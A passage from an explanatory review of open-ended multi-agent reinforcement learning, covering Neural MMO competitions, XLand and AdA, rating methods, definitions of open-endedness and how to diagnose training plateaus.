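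In one world with a sea and a beach, agents that wander onto land often fail to find their way back and die there. Their remains contain the material new agents need to grow, so this material gradually moves from the sea to the beach. When agents had a built-in compass, some evolved to walk inland, eat the remains and return to the water, which the researchers called mining. This behavior appeared in all four runs on maps of 256 by 256 cells or larger, but in three of four at 128 by 128 and two of four at 64 by 64.

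Bejjani and colleagues tested whether a large world is equivalent to many small ones side by side, with more chances for a lucky mutation. They compared 4 large worlds with 64 small ones that had the same total area, resources and starting population. Mining appeared in every large world but only unreliably in the small ones, where many populations died out. The researchers suggest that a big population produces more mutations, and that a successful mutant takes longer to spread across a big map, which gives other variants time to develop.

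Yet on a map of fixed size, the starting population made no significant difference to how often mining evolved. Populations that began with between 128 and 8,192 agents all moved toward the number that the resources could support within 50,000 steps. Adding resources did help, because it allowed a larger population to last. This supports the warning about relying on numbers alone, since adding agents to a world that limits the population has no lasting effect unless somebody also adds space or food.

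The runs also suggest that a large population can find a new behavior and then stop finding others. In a typical run on a medium-sized map, the miners had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population changed little over the remaining 1.8 million steps. In one of the largest worlds, material built up again at the ends of the beach and some agents evolved mining a second time. The agents had no memory and very small networks, so they may have missed strategies that better learners would find.

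### Strategies that the agents missed

Neural MMO provides stronger evidence of such a limit in the learner. In 2021, Suarez and colleagues also trained agents on maps of 1,024 by 1,024 tiles, with up to 1,024 agents. The agents learned to explore, forage and fight much as before, but training was less stable, and the policies got worse with further training. Agents trained on the small maps did better on the large maps than agents trained there.

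The hand-written forager lived for about 3,224 ticks on the large maps, while agents that had learned to forage lived for 356. Neither could fight, so dangerous neighbors don't confound the comparison. The hand-written program searched for the best nearby route to food and water, ignored other agents and drifted toward the center of the map. The learners had therefore not found a much better strategy that was available.

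Teams did no better. The researchers grouped 128 agents into teams of four with shared rewards, but had to add a reward for attacking before the agents learned anything significant. The teams then split into pairs and fought other pairs, which the researchers did not find "particularly compelling".

### Professions, trade and designed tasks

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems*, report on a 2022 public contest with 1,679 submissions, in which 16 teams of eight agents scored points for exploring, foraging, finding equipment and defeating others. Hand-written programs did well early on, but learned policies overtook them, and the best learned scores were still rising at the end. Chen and colleagues concluded that the entrants had not reached the environment's upper limit. They are probably right, but scores rose partly because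 people kept redesigning their entries, so the rise doesn't show that an autocurriculum would have kept going by itself.

The next version added professions, tools and a market where agents could set prices. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) describes a second contest, which used this version and ranked teams by how long they survived and how many opponents they killed. Agents had limited room in their packs, so they tended to keep weapons and healing potions and sell other supplies. They usually asked more for better weapons, and sometimes cut the price of top-level goods that would otherwise be too expensive to sell. The organizers had not expected such humanlike trading, which the new market made possible.

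But most of the new content was too hard or not worth the trouble. No entry did well until the organizers supplied a trained baseline for entrants to build on, and only three entrants won all ten of their games against the organizers' stronger agents. Suárez, Isola and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Neural MMO 2.0* that even the best entries had not learned to use all the game's systems, and that teammates specialized little. They think the likely cause was the survival goal, which was so broad that it always favored a few dominant strategies. For example, an agent that could do well by fighting had no reason to learn herbalism.

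In 2019, the project treated survival as an open-ended goal that would lead agents to complex behavior. Version 2.0 instead let researchers assign tasks, such as reaching a place, earning gold or obtaining a full set of armor. A task gives an agent a reason to learn a profession even when the profession would not help it live longer. The designer, as well as the rivals, then decides what the agents learn. *Syllabus* (2024) applied methods that choose training tasks automatically, using feedback from all 128 agents.

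### The 2023 competition

Choe, Suárez and colleagues (2025), in *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, report how well agents could carry out such tasks. The baseline's training set contained 1,297 tasks, many of them easy, such as eating and drinking. The 63 evaluation tasks were mostly hard and covered survival, combat, exploration, trade and every skill and item. Only 2.1% of the tasks appeared in both sets. Each world held 128 agents, and entrants could train for at most eight hours on a powerful graphics processor. The organizers retrained the leading entries for eight hours on their own hardware, which allowed between 15 and 22 million steps.

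In the final, nine entries shared each world, with 14 agents apiece. The best entry, by a team called Takeru, completed 25.21% of its tasks. Yao Feng's entry completed 24.88%, and the organizers declared the two tied for first place. The third-place entry completed 12.56%, and the organizers' baseline completed 6.39%.

These percentages also depend on the opponents. When Takeru's policy controlled all 128 agents, it completed only 17.09% of its tasks, because strong opponents interfere with one another. A score of 100% may be impossible when some agents' tasks are to kill others.

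Still, the agents left much of the game unused. The winners blamed sparse rewards, which an agent receives too rarely to learn much from. Eating is easy to learn because an agent finds food by chance and is rewarded at once. To be rewarded for equipping a high-level item, it must first survive, train the right skill and obtain the item, which it may never do. Takeru's team found that agents had trouble making any progress on the difficult tasks. Larger and more elaborate networks did not help significantly, so the team concluded that the rewards were the bottleneck.

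The team did benefit from a small bonus for causing many kinds of game event, such as buying, selling, using items and doing damage. It also no longer ended training games when only eight agents were left, since many of the rewards for difficult tasks came late. Yao Feng found the event bonus "not very useful" and instead rewarded agents for health, experience, armor, damage and gold. Both winners did better by making the same simplification, which was to stop agents from giving away items or gold.

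Sparse rewards also explain why 127 other agents could not provide the missing curriculum. Competition pushes an agent toward whichever of its existing policies still works, so it leads to new skills only if the useful behavior already occurs occasionally. If no agent ever equips a high-level item, competition cannot make that behavior more common.

The unfinished tasks were possible within the rules, so the agents had not exhausted the environment. They had reached a learner limit, but the competition can't show whether more training would have overcome it, because the organizers stopped training after eight hours. The hide-and-seek agents needed 31.7 billion frames to learn ramp defense, over a thousand times as many steps as the competition agents had.

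Much longer runs have since become practical. *Meta MMO* (Choe, Suárez and Sullivan, 2024) presents a faster set of smaller games that allows runs of a billion steps on a gaming desktop, and reports training one network to play several of them. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) lists Neural MMO 3 among the complex simulators that the software can run, and PufferAI's *PufferLib 3.0* reports training speeds of 500,000 to a million steps per second on Neural MMO. At that rate, it would take less than a minute to gather the experience that the 2023 entries gathered in eight hours. A long run could show whether the difficult tasks need only more practice or a different kind of reward.

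### Kinship as a source of new conflicts

Rosseau and colleagues propose to keep the pressure changing by altering whom an agent competes with. Each agent gets a genotype, a short string of numbers that stand for genes. Its reward is its own payoff plus the payoff of every other agent, weighted by how similar their genotypes are:

r*ᵢ = rᵢ + Σ h(i, j) rⱼ, summed over every other agent j,

where h(i, j) is the fraction of genes that agents i and j share. Biologists call the underlying idea inclusive fitness: an animal can spread its genes by helping relatives as well as by having offspring.

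Suppose that an agent loses c by helping another agent, which gains b. A selfish agent never helps. Under the new reward, an agent benefits from helping when h × b is greater than c, where h is the share of genes the two agents have in common. If they share three-quarters of their genes, one should give up 1 so that the other gains 2, since three-quarters of 2 is 1.5. Rosseau and colleagues tested this with 64 simple learners that repeatedly chose whether to help one another, and the learners cooperated roughly when h × b was greater than c.

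Rosseau and colleagues hope to move the idea to Neural MMO, where agents would reproduce and their genes would occasionally mutate. While food was plentiful, an agent would gain by helping even distant relatives. As the population grew and food ran short, it would do better to save resources for close relatives, so former allies would become rivals. Alliances could also overlap. If A shares 60% of its genes with both B and C, but B and C share only 20% with each other, A might have to mediate between two enemies or help one destroy the other. The researchers expect an arms race of increasingly complex strategies.

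So far that is a hypothesis. Their experiments had no map, no food and no sequence of actions to learn. They showed that the reward produces cooperation, but did not show that it produces a series of new skills. The proposal would address one possible cause of a plateau, a social situation that stops changing, but would do less about the difficulties that the competitions exposed. The proposed rewards still depend on survival and reproduction, so agents could again settle on a few dominant strategies and ignore the rest of the game. Changing alliances also would not make a rare reward easier to find.

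## Did XLand avoid a plateau by generating new games?

In hide-and-seek, new problems came from the agents' opponents. Another way to avoid a plateau is to change the game before the agents have nothing left to learn from it. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind's attempt to do this in XLand, a simulated 3D environment. A program generated new games throughout training and gave each agent the ones that suited its current ability.

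### Games built from four relations

An XLand task consists of a world, a goal for each player and a set of co-players. The world is the initial layout of floors at several heights, ramps between them and movable objects, along with the players' starting positions and gadgets. The co-players are the policies that control the one or two other players. Changing any of these can change what the agent should do. An agent whose goal is to hold a purple sphere may only need to walk up to one, but it will need a different plan if a co-player with the same goal gets there first.

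Each player carries one of two gadgets. A freeze gadget holds an object still for five seconds. A tagging gadget removes an object or another player for three seconds, after which the object or player returns to its starting point. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. The agent receives a small camera image and a description of its own goal, but not the other players' goals. It also doesn't receive its reward as an input, so it has to work out from the image whether it has reached the goal.

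Goals use four relations: near, on, see and hold. Each relates two things, such as a player, a floor or a colored object. For example, near(purple sphere, opponent) is true when an opponent is within a meter of a purple sphere. There are 212 basic statements of this kind, and a goal can also require a statement to be false. Up to three statements joined by "and" make an option, and up to three options joined by "or" make a goal. The player earns 1 at every step when all the statements in at least one option are true, and 0 otherwise. In symbols, the reward in state s is

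r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s),

where φᵢⱼ(s) is 1 if statement j of option i holds in that state and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose an agent's goal is either to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or to be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding the yellow sphere. If the agent stands empty-handed beside the yellow sphere with nobody in sight, it meets neither option and earns nothing. When an empty-handed opponent walks into view, the agent meets the second option and earns 1 per step until the opponent leaves or takes the yellow sphere.

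Hide-and-seek needs only one statement per player. The seeker's goal is see(me, opponent), and the hider's is not see(opponent, me).

Stooke and colleagues also measure how far the players' goals conflict. They list every combination of true and false for the statements in those goals and keep the combinations that reward at least one player. The game's competitiveness is the share of these that do not reward everyone. For example, if one player must hold a yellow sphere and the other must be near a yellow pyramid, three of the four combinations reward somebody and one of those rewards both, so the competitiveness is 2/3. Hide-and-seek scores 1. Randomly generated games were almost never fully competitive, so they wrote a search program that adjusts a game until it has roughly the competitiveness they want.

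They estimate that there are more than 10^16 layouts on a grid of 9 by 9 tiles, and more than 10^37 different two-player games.

### Three loops of training

Many of these tasks are too easy or too hard for a given agent to learn from. XLand's training method addresses this with three nested loops.

The innermost loop is ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the agent's network every few seconds as it plays its current tasks.

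The middle loop chooses the tasks. A program proposes one, the agent plays it ten times, and a control policy that acts at random also plays it ten times. The task enters training only if it passes three tests:

- The agent seldom scores highly, so it still has something to learn.
- The agent usually does better than the random policy, so the task is not hopeless.
- The random policy scores badly, so the task takes some skill.

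Each test needs a threshold: a "high" score might mean more than 450 of the possible 900. Thresholds that help a beginner may hold back a better agent, so the researchers adjust them by population-based training. They train several agents at once, each with its own thresholds, and compare them periodically. If one agent does at least as well as another on every measure and clearly better overall, a copy of it replaces the weaker agent. The copy keeps the network and the current tasks, but some of its thresholds change slightly at random. This cycle of comparison and replacement takes place over hours.

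The outermost loop takes days and replaces the whole population with a new generation of untrained networks. The new agents learn partly by imitating the previous generation's best agent for their first four billion steps, then learn from reward alone. The best agent of each generation also joins the pool of co-players, which at first contains only a player that does nothing and one that acts at random. The growing pool resembles league training, which DeepMind introduced in 2019 to counter cycling in the video game StarCraft II.

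The first two generations used a different reward, which Stooke and colleagues call self reward-play. After the agent reaches its goal, it is rewarded for undoing it, then for reaching it again, and so on. The reward at step t is |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|, so the agent earns 1 whenever its ordinary reward switches between 0 and 1. The agent is like two players with opposite goals taking turns. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that moves things around risks spoiling a state that already earns reward. Self reward-play removes that risk and gives the agent a reason to keep changing its surroundings.

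### Scoring thousands of unlike games

An average of raw scores across XLand's games would mean little, because a perfect player might earn 800 in one game and 20 in another. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide an agent's score in each game by the best score that any mixture of known agents can guarantee against the toughest co-players. This divisor is the value of a Nash equilibrium among the agents trained so far. It stands in for a perfect player's score, which nobody can calculate.

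They then sort the resulting scores from worst to best and read off the percentiles. An agent that scores 82% at the 10th percentile achieves at least 82% of the reference score in nine games out of ten. One agent counts as better than another only if it does at least as well at every percentile from 0 to 50 and better at one or more. The comparison deliberately stops at the median, so an agent that plays 40% of games very well and fails the rest gets no credit for those 40%.

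A separate measure, participation, is the share of tasks in which the agent earns any reward. One successful step in a two-minute episode is enough.

### Results over five generations

The researchers tested the agents on 1,678 pairs of worlds and games that they had kept out of training. They combined each pair with seven co-players, which made 11,746 tasks.

After two generations of self reward-play, the best agent participated in 91% of the tasks but scored only 23% at the 10th percentile and 79% at the median. It could reach most goals but had not learned to stay there. By the end of the fifth generation, participation had risen to 95%, the 10th percentile score to 82% and the median to 112%. The scores are relative to agents that the team had trained earlier, often on simpler versions of XLand, so they can exceed 100% and do not compare the agents with people.

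Stooke and colleagues looked into the missing 5% and found tasks that a human could not do either, such as making an opponent pick something up. In one task, a bug had put the object out of reach. The final agent earned some reward in every task that was possible.

DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), which announced the work, reports that each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, which combined about 700,000 games with 4,000 worlds. Those games are a tiny fraction of the 10^37 possible ones, so the agents must have learned something that carried over from one game to another.

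Further evidence comes from 42 hand-designed tasks that the researchers also kept out of training. The final agent averaged 585 out of 900 on these and scored at least once in 36 of them. In capture the flag, the best fourth-generation agent could take the opponent's cube but often got lost on the way home, while the fifth-generation agent usually found its way back. In hide-and-seek, the fourth-generation seeker stood still once it saw the hider. The fifth-generation seeker followed the hider closely and rarely lost sight of it.

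The skills also helped with further learning. Stooke and colleagues trained the final agent on individual hand-made tasks for another 100 million steps, which took about 30 minutes. Its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the 900-point maximum, while previously untrained agents reached 9% with the same training. When Baker and colleagues retrained the hide-and-seek networks on new tasks, the earlier training helped much less. The two tests differ in many ways, but it seems plausible that practice in hundreds of thousands of games produces more reusable skills than practice in one.

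### What the agents could not do

In one hand-made world, the target stood on a high floor with no ramp. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. DeepMind describes this as a glimpse of tool use but says such behavior often looks accidental. The agent failed when a task required several ramps. It also fell into a chasm it should have bridged and could not get out.

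These failures come from the program that made the training worlds, which ensured that ramps connected the floors and that nobody could get trapped. The physics allowed agents to build ramps, as the slab shows, but no training task required it, so generating millions of tasks under these rules didn't help them learn the skill.

The agent also failed to lead a co-player to a particular floor, even though the co-player was programmed to follow it. The agent needed to discover this behavior, but it didn't experiment with the co-player as it did with objects. After half an hour of extra training on this task, the agent succeeded consistently, so its earlier failure didn't show that the environment or the network had reached a limit.

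### Which parts of the method mattered?

Stooke and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. With the full method, agents that started from untrained networks reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps. Participation fell significantly when they removed either task filtering or self reward-play, and the agents learned nothing useful when they removed both.

"Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents" measured the best agent's 10th-percentile score after 20 billion steps in a setup like that of the third generation. Removing population-based training lowered the score by about 20%. Replacing the network's goal-attention module as well, which estimates the value of each option in a goal separately, with a simpler design lowered it by about another 30%. Removing only task filtering lowered it by about 65%.

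The large effect of filtering is consistent with the problems that sparse rewards caused in the Neural MMO competition. XLand's filter selects tasks in which the agent already has some success, so harder tasks pass the filter as the agent improves. From the third generation on, the selected games became more competitive and offered fewer options, and the opponents became stronger, although nobody had programmed these trends.

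To test whether new generations helped, the researchers kept training the fourth generation and compared it with the fifth. The fifth overtook it, even when both had trained for the same length of time after the split. So the fourth generation's slower progress was at least partly due to a limit of the learner, since there were still better policies to find in the same environment.

The comparison doesn't show why a new generation helped, since the fifth also had the best fourth-generation agent as an additional co-player. A later experiment separates the two explanations better. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained a network for 25 billion steps, then trained an identical new network that began by imitating it. The new network did much better, even when they counted the old network's experience as part of the new one's.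 They suspect that networks form bad internal representations early in training and have trouble getting rid of them. Starting again helped less each time, so it postpones this kind of plateau but may not prevent it.

### How much came from opponents?

XLand is a multiplayer environment, but its opponents adapt much more slowly than those in hide-and-seek. An agent trains only with co-players from earlier generations, never with the current version of itself or its rivals, so its co-players stay the same for days while it learns. The pool of co-players gained a strong new player only four times before the last generation began. A single co-player can still behave in many ways, because it pursues a different goal in each game.

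No published experiment removed the opponents while keeping the rest of the method, so their contribution is unknown. There is some evidence that they were not enough by themselves, since the agents trained without filtering and self reward-play learned nothing useful despite having a varied pool of co-players. But those co-players did not adapt to the beginners, and some may have been far too strong for them. Ordinary self-play, which matches opponents by skill, might have done better.

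XLand's training worlds show that task selection can produce complexity without opponents. The researchers began with an open room and a single agent that had to find a yellow object. A program made random changes to the room and kept the new versions in which the agent succeeded at least once in 100 attempts but less than half the time. As the agent improved, the worlds acquired long routes, forks, narrow ledges and hidden targets, much as in an arms race but with a simple rule in place of a rival.

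Stooke and colleagues tested their agents on hide-and-seek, which was not among the training games. They saved 13 versions of the fifth-generation agent during training and had every version play every other in 1,000 worlds. Later versions were generally better at both hiding and seeking, and progress alternated, with hiding improving for a while and then seeking. The versions had never trained against one another, although the results alone would probably suggest that hiders and seekers had been driving each other to improve. The researchers think the agents picked up the relevant skills in other games, for instance ones where one player had to see another who was busy with something else.

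So alternating improvement is not proof of an autocurriculum between the two sides. An agent can also get better at a contest by practicing other games, which could help when progress within the contest has stalled.

### Many games, but how much depth?

Stooke and colleagues call their method "potentially" open-ended and say that the only limits on learning are the "expressivity of the environment space" and the agent's network. The first limit is exhaustion and the second is the learner limit, so the statement would be true even of a good learning method in tic-tac-toe. Whether XLand is open-ended depends on how much an agent can learn before it reaches those limits.

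The number of games in XLand is a poor guide to whether it avoided a plateau, because one method can solve many different problems. Long multiplication, for example, works for all of the more than 10^37 pairs of 19-digit numbers. Many XLand games differ only in whether a sphere is purple or yellow, and "Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents" assumes that swapping colors hardly affects difficulty. An agent that can find objects, carry them, keep them away from others and check whether its goal is met has most of what it needs for a vast number of games.

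XLand could be deep despite having only four relations and two gadgets, since Go has even fewer elements. It can also express strategic games, such as capture the flag and a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players pick up colored spheres. But we lack evidence that the agents discovered much of that strategy. In the rock-paper-scissors game, the fifth-generation agent faced an opponent that always went for the yellow sphere. It learned to steal that sphere, but it didn't seek out the purple one, which beats yellow. In hide-and-seek, the agent ran from the seeker when it was the hider, and often went up a ramp to the far side of a platform. That is closer to the first stage of OpenAI's hide-and-seek game than to its forts and box surfing, though XLand's agents had no way to lock an object for more than five seconds.

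The scoring system may be partly responsible. It rewards competence in almost every game and gives no extra credit for exceptional play in a minority of them. Stooke and colleagues say their agents learned generally useful habits rather than the best strategy for any one task. XLand is therefore a good test of whether new games keep producing broader skill, but a weak test of whether they produce ever deeper strategies.

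Even for breadth, the experiment's five generations were too few to establish open-endedness. Participation had already reached its ceiling, since the final agent scored in every possible test task. The percentile scores had more room to rise, and their scale has no fixed top because the reference score goes up during training whenever a new generation does better. But agents could still stop improving on that scale. The results do show that replacing tasks and networks kept progress going past points where simpler versions of the method stalled.

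### AdA and the hidden rules

Bauer and colleagues changed the environment as well as the agent. Their version, XLand 2.0, adds production rules, each with a condition and a list of products. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. A task can have several rules, and the program can hide all or part of them from the player.

This allows for tasks that require several steps. In one hand-made task, the player has to hold a black cube, but the world doesn't contain one. Bringing the right pair of objects together creates it, while another pair destroys the ingredients. The player doesn't know which pair is which, so it has to experiment. Many generated tasks require applying up to four rules in the right order and include dead ends that can make the goal impossible. The researchers estimate that there are at least 10^40 possible tasks.

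Their agent, AdA (short for Adaptive Agent), gets several attempts at each task. The world resets after every attempt, but the agent keeps its memory. In training, it had between one and six attempts, and it did best if it used the early ones to find out how the task worked. This taught it a general method of experimenting. The researchers did not update its network when they tested it on new tasks, so any improvement between attempts had to come from memory.

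AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of the test tasks. On 30 hand-made tasks, it improved about as quickly as 100 human players did. The players had first completed 23 practice tasks, and some complained of a lag in the controls, so their scores are less informative than their rate of improvement. The players could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand's generated tasks.

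Bauer and colleagues found that several kinds of scaling helped:

- Enlarging the main part of the network from 6 million to 265 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) raised scores, especially when the agent had many attempts.
- Lengthening the memory from 600 to 4,200 steps had a similar effect.
- Enlarging the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion also helped, and it helped the larger network more.

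A larger network was not enough by itself, since the largest network did much worse than one with 23 million parameters when it had no trained teacher to imitate at the start. Agents trained with at most six attempts also stopped improving after 13 attempts. This plateau was a limit of the learner, because agents kept improving through episodes of more than 30 minutes when the researchers allowed up to 24 attempts in training and extended the memory.

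Bauer and colleagues also compared two pools with the same number of tasks but different complexity, for example in how varied the terrain was. They found that low complexity could limit the benefit of a larger network. Larger networks therefore needed more complex tasks, as well as a large number of them, to keep improving. They suggest that multi-agent settings may be a good source of such complexity.

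Yet Bauer and colleagues made little use of opponents. Their main agent trained alone. A second agent trained on an equal mix of solo and two-player tasks, but in the two-player tasks both players had the same goal. Pairs of this agent learned to divide the work, for instance by passing objects over a wall. Progress came mainly from the choice of tasks. The best method kept an archive of the tasks on which the agent seemed to fall furthest short of what it could achieve, and trained it on them repeatedly. The researchers call this an "auto-curriculum", but it isn't a multi-agent autocurriculum in Leibo and colleagues' sense.

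AdA trained for five weeks, and its performance had not leveled off when the researchers stopped. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much more AdA could have improved. XLand 2.0 still assembles every task from objects, relations and types of rule that people chose in advance. Other researchers have tried to remove that restriction with environment generators that aren't limited to a fixed set of parts.

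## How can one tell whether a contest has run out of new strategies?

AdA trained mostly alone, so a rising score meant it was getting better. In a contest, however, a flat reward curve can mean either that both sides have stopped learning or that they are improving equally. Researchers therefore need other ways to detect a plateau, and a way to identify its cause.

### What a rating adds

An Elo rating is a number estimated from match results that predicts how often one player beats another. If players A and B have ratings r_A and r_B, A's expected score is

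E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, explain the formula in terms of playing strength. Each player has a strength γ, the rating is 400 × log₁₀ γ, and A's expected score is γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B).

Suppose an agent's latest version is rated 400 points above last month's. Its expected score against last month's version is then 10/11, or about 91%, which amounts to ten-to-one odds of winning if there are no draws. The reward curve could have stayed flat all month while the rating rose.

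The rating doesn't show how the agent improved. Hiders might gain 400 points by learning to lock ramps for the first time, or by learning to lock them faster. Baker and colleagues make the same criticism of Elo and of TrueSkill, a similar system. Ratings can therefore keep climbing after new strategies have stopped appearing.

A single rating per player also cannot represent strategies that beat one another in a cycle, and Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, prove that Elo can misrepresent even some games without cycles. Draws also make strong players look more evenly matched. Schröder, in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, reports that the chess program Stockfish 18 won 8,829, drew 16,773 and lost 1,398 of 27,000 games against other strong programs. Its score of 63.8% corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points, but the lead would be about 320 if only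 decisive games counted.

### Old opponents, behavior counts and transfer tests

Researchers who evolve competing populations have long tested new players against old ones. In a master tournament, the best individual of each generation plays the best of every other generation. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) distinguishes historical progress (doing better against earlier opponents) from global progress (doing better against later ones as well). It also recommends opponents from a separate run of the same experiment as a fairer test, because two sides that evolved together may share blind spots.

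A master tournament counts wins without showing which opponents a player beat. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) gives an example in which strategy A defeats 499 of 500 opponents and strategy B defeats 498. A ranks higher even if B always beats A. A dominance tournament instead lists only strategies that beat every earlier strategy on the list, and it needs far fewer games. For Go, *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the sum of scores against the program's own past networks, because Elo ratings take more computation.

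A strategy that beats all its predecessors may still be an old idea carried out better, so researchers have to look at what the agents do. Measures of behavior, such as how far the hide-and-seek agents moved boxes, can help. But distance doesn't show where a box went, and good measures become harder to design as worlds grow. Box surfing, the most surprising of the six stages, increased box movement only slightly, so a researcher who tracked that measure without watching videos could easily have missed it.

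Transfer tests, such as the five tasks Baker and colleagues gave their agents, measure whether skills are reusable, not whether they are new. If the two construction tasks had been the only measure, the agents would have seemed to stop learning before they built their first fort.

### Novel and learnable, but to whom?

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a general definition that needs no list of behaviors. A system produces a series of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, such as the policies saved during a training run. An observer studies the artifacts up to time t and then predicts a later one, X_T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error in that prediction. The series is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ such that

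E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)],

where E stands for the average over chance. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is still to come. The series is learnable if, for every T and all t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Seeing more of the series always makes its later members easier to predict. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets both conditions.

A television showing random noise fails the first condition because, once the observer has learned how the noise is distributed, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the television to an arbitrary new kind of noise, it fails the second condition, because seeing the earlier kinds doesn't help the observer predict the next.

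Whether a contest has run out of new strategies depends on the observer, even when the training run is the same. To an expert, the Go program AlphaGo was both novel and learnable, because it kept finding ways to beat people and they improved by studying its games. Hughes and colleagues contrast this with two other observers of AlphaZero, its successor. An oracle who already knows perfect Go, and who only predicts how often AlphaZero will beat it, never finds a new version novel. An average player finds AlphaZero novel at first but eventually can no longer learn from its strange style.

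The answer also depends on how long the observer watches. No finite run can show that novelty never ends, so Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions up to some time horizon. For AdA, they put that horizon at about one month. They think novelty then began to level off because the tasks were not rich enough and the network was too small. AdA's performance was still rising after five weeks, but this could be because it was getting better at familiar kinds of task. The one-month figure is an interpretation of AdA's results, since nobody measured how well an observer could predict its behavior.

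Hughes and colleagues' definition leaves the choice of observer free, but they argue that a claim of open-endedness can be tested once the observer is fixed, so it need not be a matter of taste. For instance, researchers could ask people or language models to predict the next artifact. Hughes and colleagues also suggest that all sufficiently good predictors might eventually agree. *ROTATE* (2025) already uses the definition to describe a method of training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates.

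*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* raises a more serious objection, which is that behavior can be novel and learnable without being better. Hiders might perform a dance before each game and keep making it more elaborate. An observer trying to predict their movements could find the dances endlessly novel and learnable, even if the hiders never got better at hiding. Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide which features matter, so an observer could ignore the dancing, but then their definition works only if somebody has already decided what counts as skill.

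The rival definition measures useful information instead. The "bit-equivalent" of a reward level is the least information about the environment that an agent needs, on average, to choose an action that earns that much. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the bit-equivalent of its reward grow in proportion to time. Identifying one of N possible actions takes at most log N units of information, so an environment with a finite number of actions cannot be open-ended. Neither unlimited rewards nor infinitely many actions are enough to make an environment open-ended. The proofs cover only simple problems in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and sees a reward. If the same reasoning extends to Go, with each complete strategy treated as one action, Go is not open-ended, because it has a finite number of strategies.

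Two other proposals are also stricter than Hughes and colleagues'. *A Matter of Time* (2026) requires novelty to keep exceeding what a fixed, finite description could generate, so a system must change the rules by which it reaches new states. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, look for a small set of basic operations and rules for combining them that yield an unlimited range of solutions. They object that agents in systems like XLand tend to replay whole skills in familiar situations and seldom break them into parts to recombine elsewhere.

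These definitions help researchers decide what would count as endless progress, but a researcher whose agents have stopped improving has the more practical problem of finding out why.

### Separating the four causes

The four causes of a plateau respond to different changes, so a researcher can try the changes one at a time.

| Suspected cause | Change or test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
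| Disengagement | Handicap the stronger side, or give each learner opponents near its own level | Both sides start learning again under the same rules |
| Cycling | Play the newest agents against saved older ones | The newest agents lose to strategies that earlier agents had learned to beat |
| Learner limit | Add compute, enlarge the network or change the training settings | New strategies appear in the unchanged game |
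| Exhaustion | Enlarge the environment | New strategies appear there, although extra compute had produced none in the old one |

It makes sense to begin with the first two, which usually take little effort. A win rate stuck near 0% or 100% is a warning sign of disengagement. This can occur even in self-play if the game has unequal roles, as hide-and-seek does, and the rules favor one side.

The test for exhaustion, which is to enlarge the world and see whether progress resumes, is the easiest to misread. A larger world may offer new strategies, but it may also rebalance the sides or make old strategies easier to discover by accident, as random layouts seem to have done in hide-and-seek. Resumed progress therefore doesn't prove that the smaller world had run out of strategies. If extra compute fails to help, that doesn't prove it either, because a different learning method might still succeed.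 In most games, a researcher can infer exhaustion only after ruling out other explanations for the plateau.

Another test is to freeze the best agent and train a new opponent solely to beat it. If the opponent succeeds, at least one useful strategy was left to find. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a Go program that plays at close to superhuman level but consistently loses to an opponent trained this way. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), the program's estimated rating rises above the best human rating on record when it searches twice as many positions per move. Hughes and colleagues cite earlier attacks of this kind, some simple enough for amateurs to learn, as a reminder that an open-ended system can leave large parts of a game unexplored. If the new opponent fails, the result is inconclusive, because the opponent's own learning method may be too limited to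 find a winning strategy.

### Hex, where the ceiling is known

No guesswork is needed when a perfect player is available for comparison. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) uses the game of Hex because the board can be enlarged without changing the rules. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9.

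Jones trained about 200 agents on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 using the AlphaZero method, in which a neural network suggests moves, a search looks ahead to find better ones, and the network learns from games played using the search. Jones varied the networks' depth and width and how long they trained, saved 2,800 versions during training, and rated them from about 700 million games. Perfect play was rated zero, so weaker agents had negative ratings.

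For each board, Jones plotted the best rating that any agent had reached with a given amount of training compute. The curve starts flat at the level of random play, rises by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, and flattens again at zero. The best agents played as well as MoHex, a perfect opponent. No strategy can do better against such an opponent, so this final plateau is a clear case of exhaustion.

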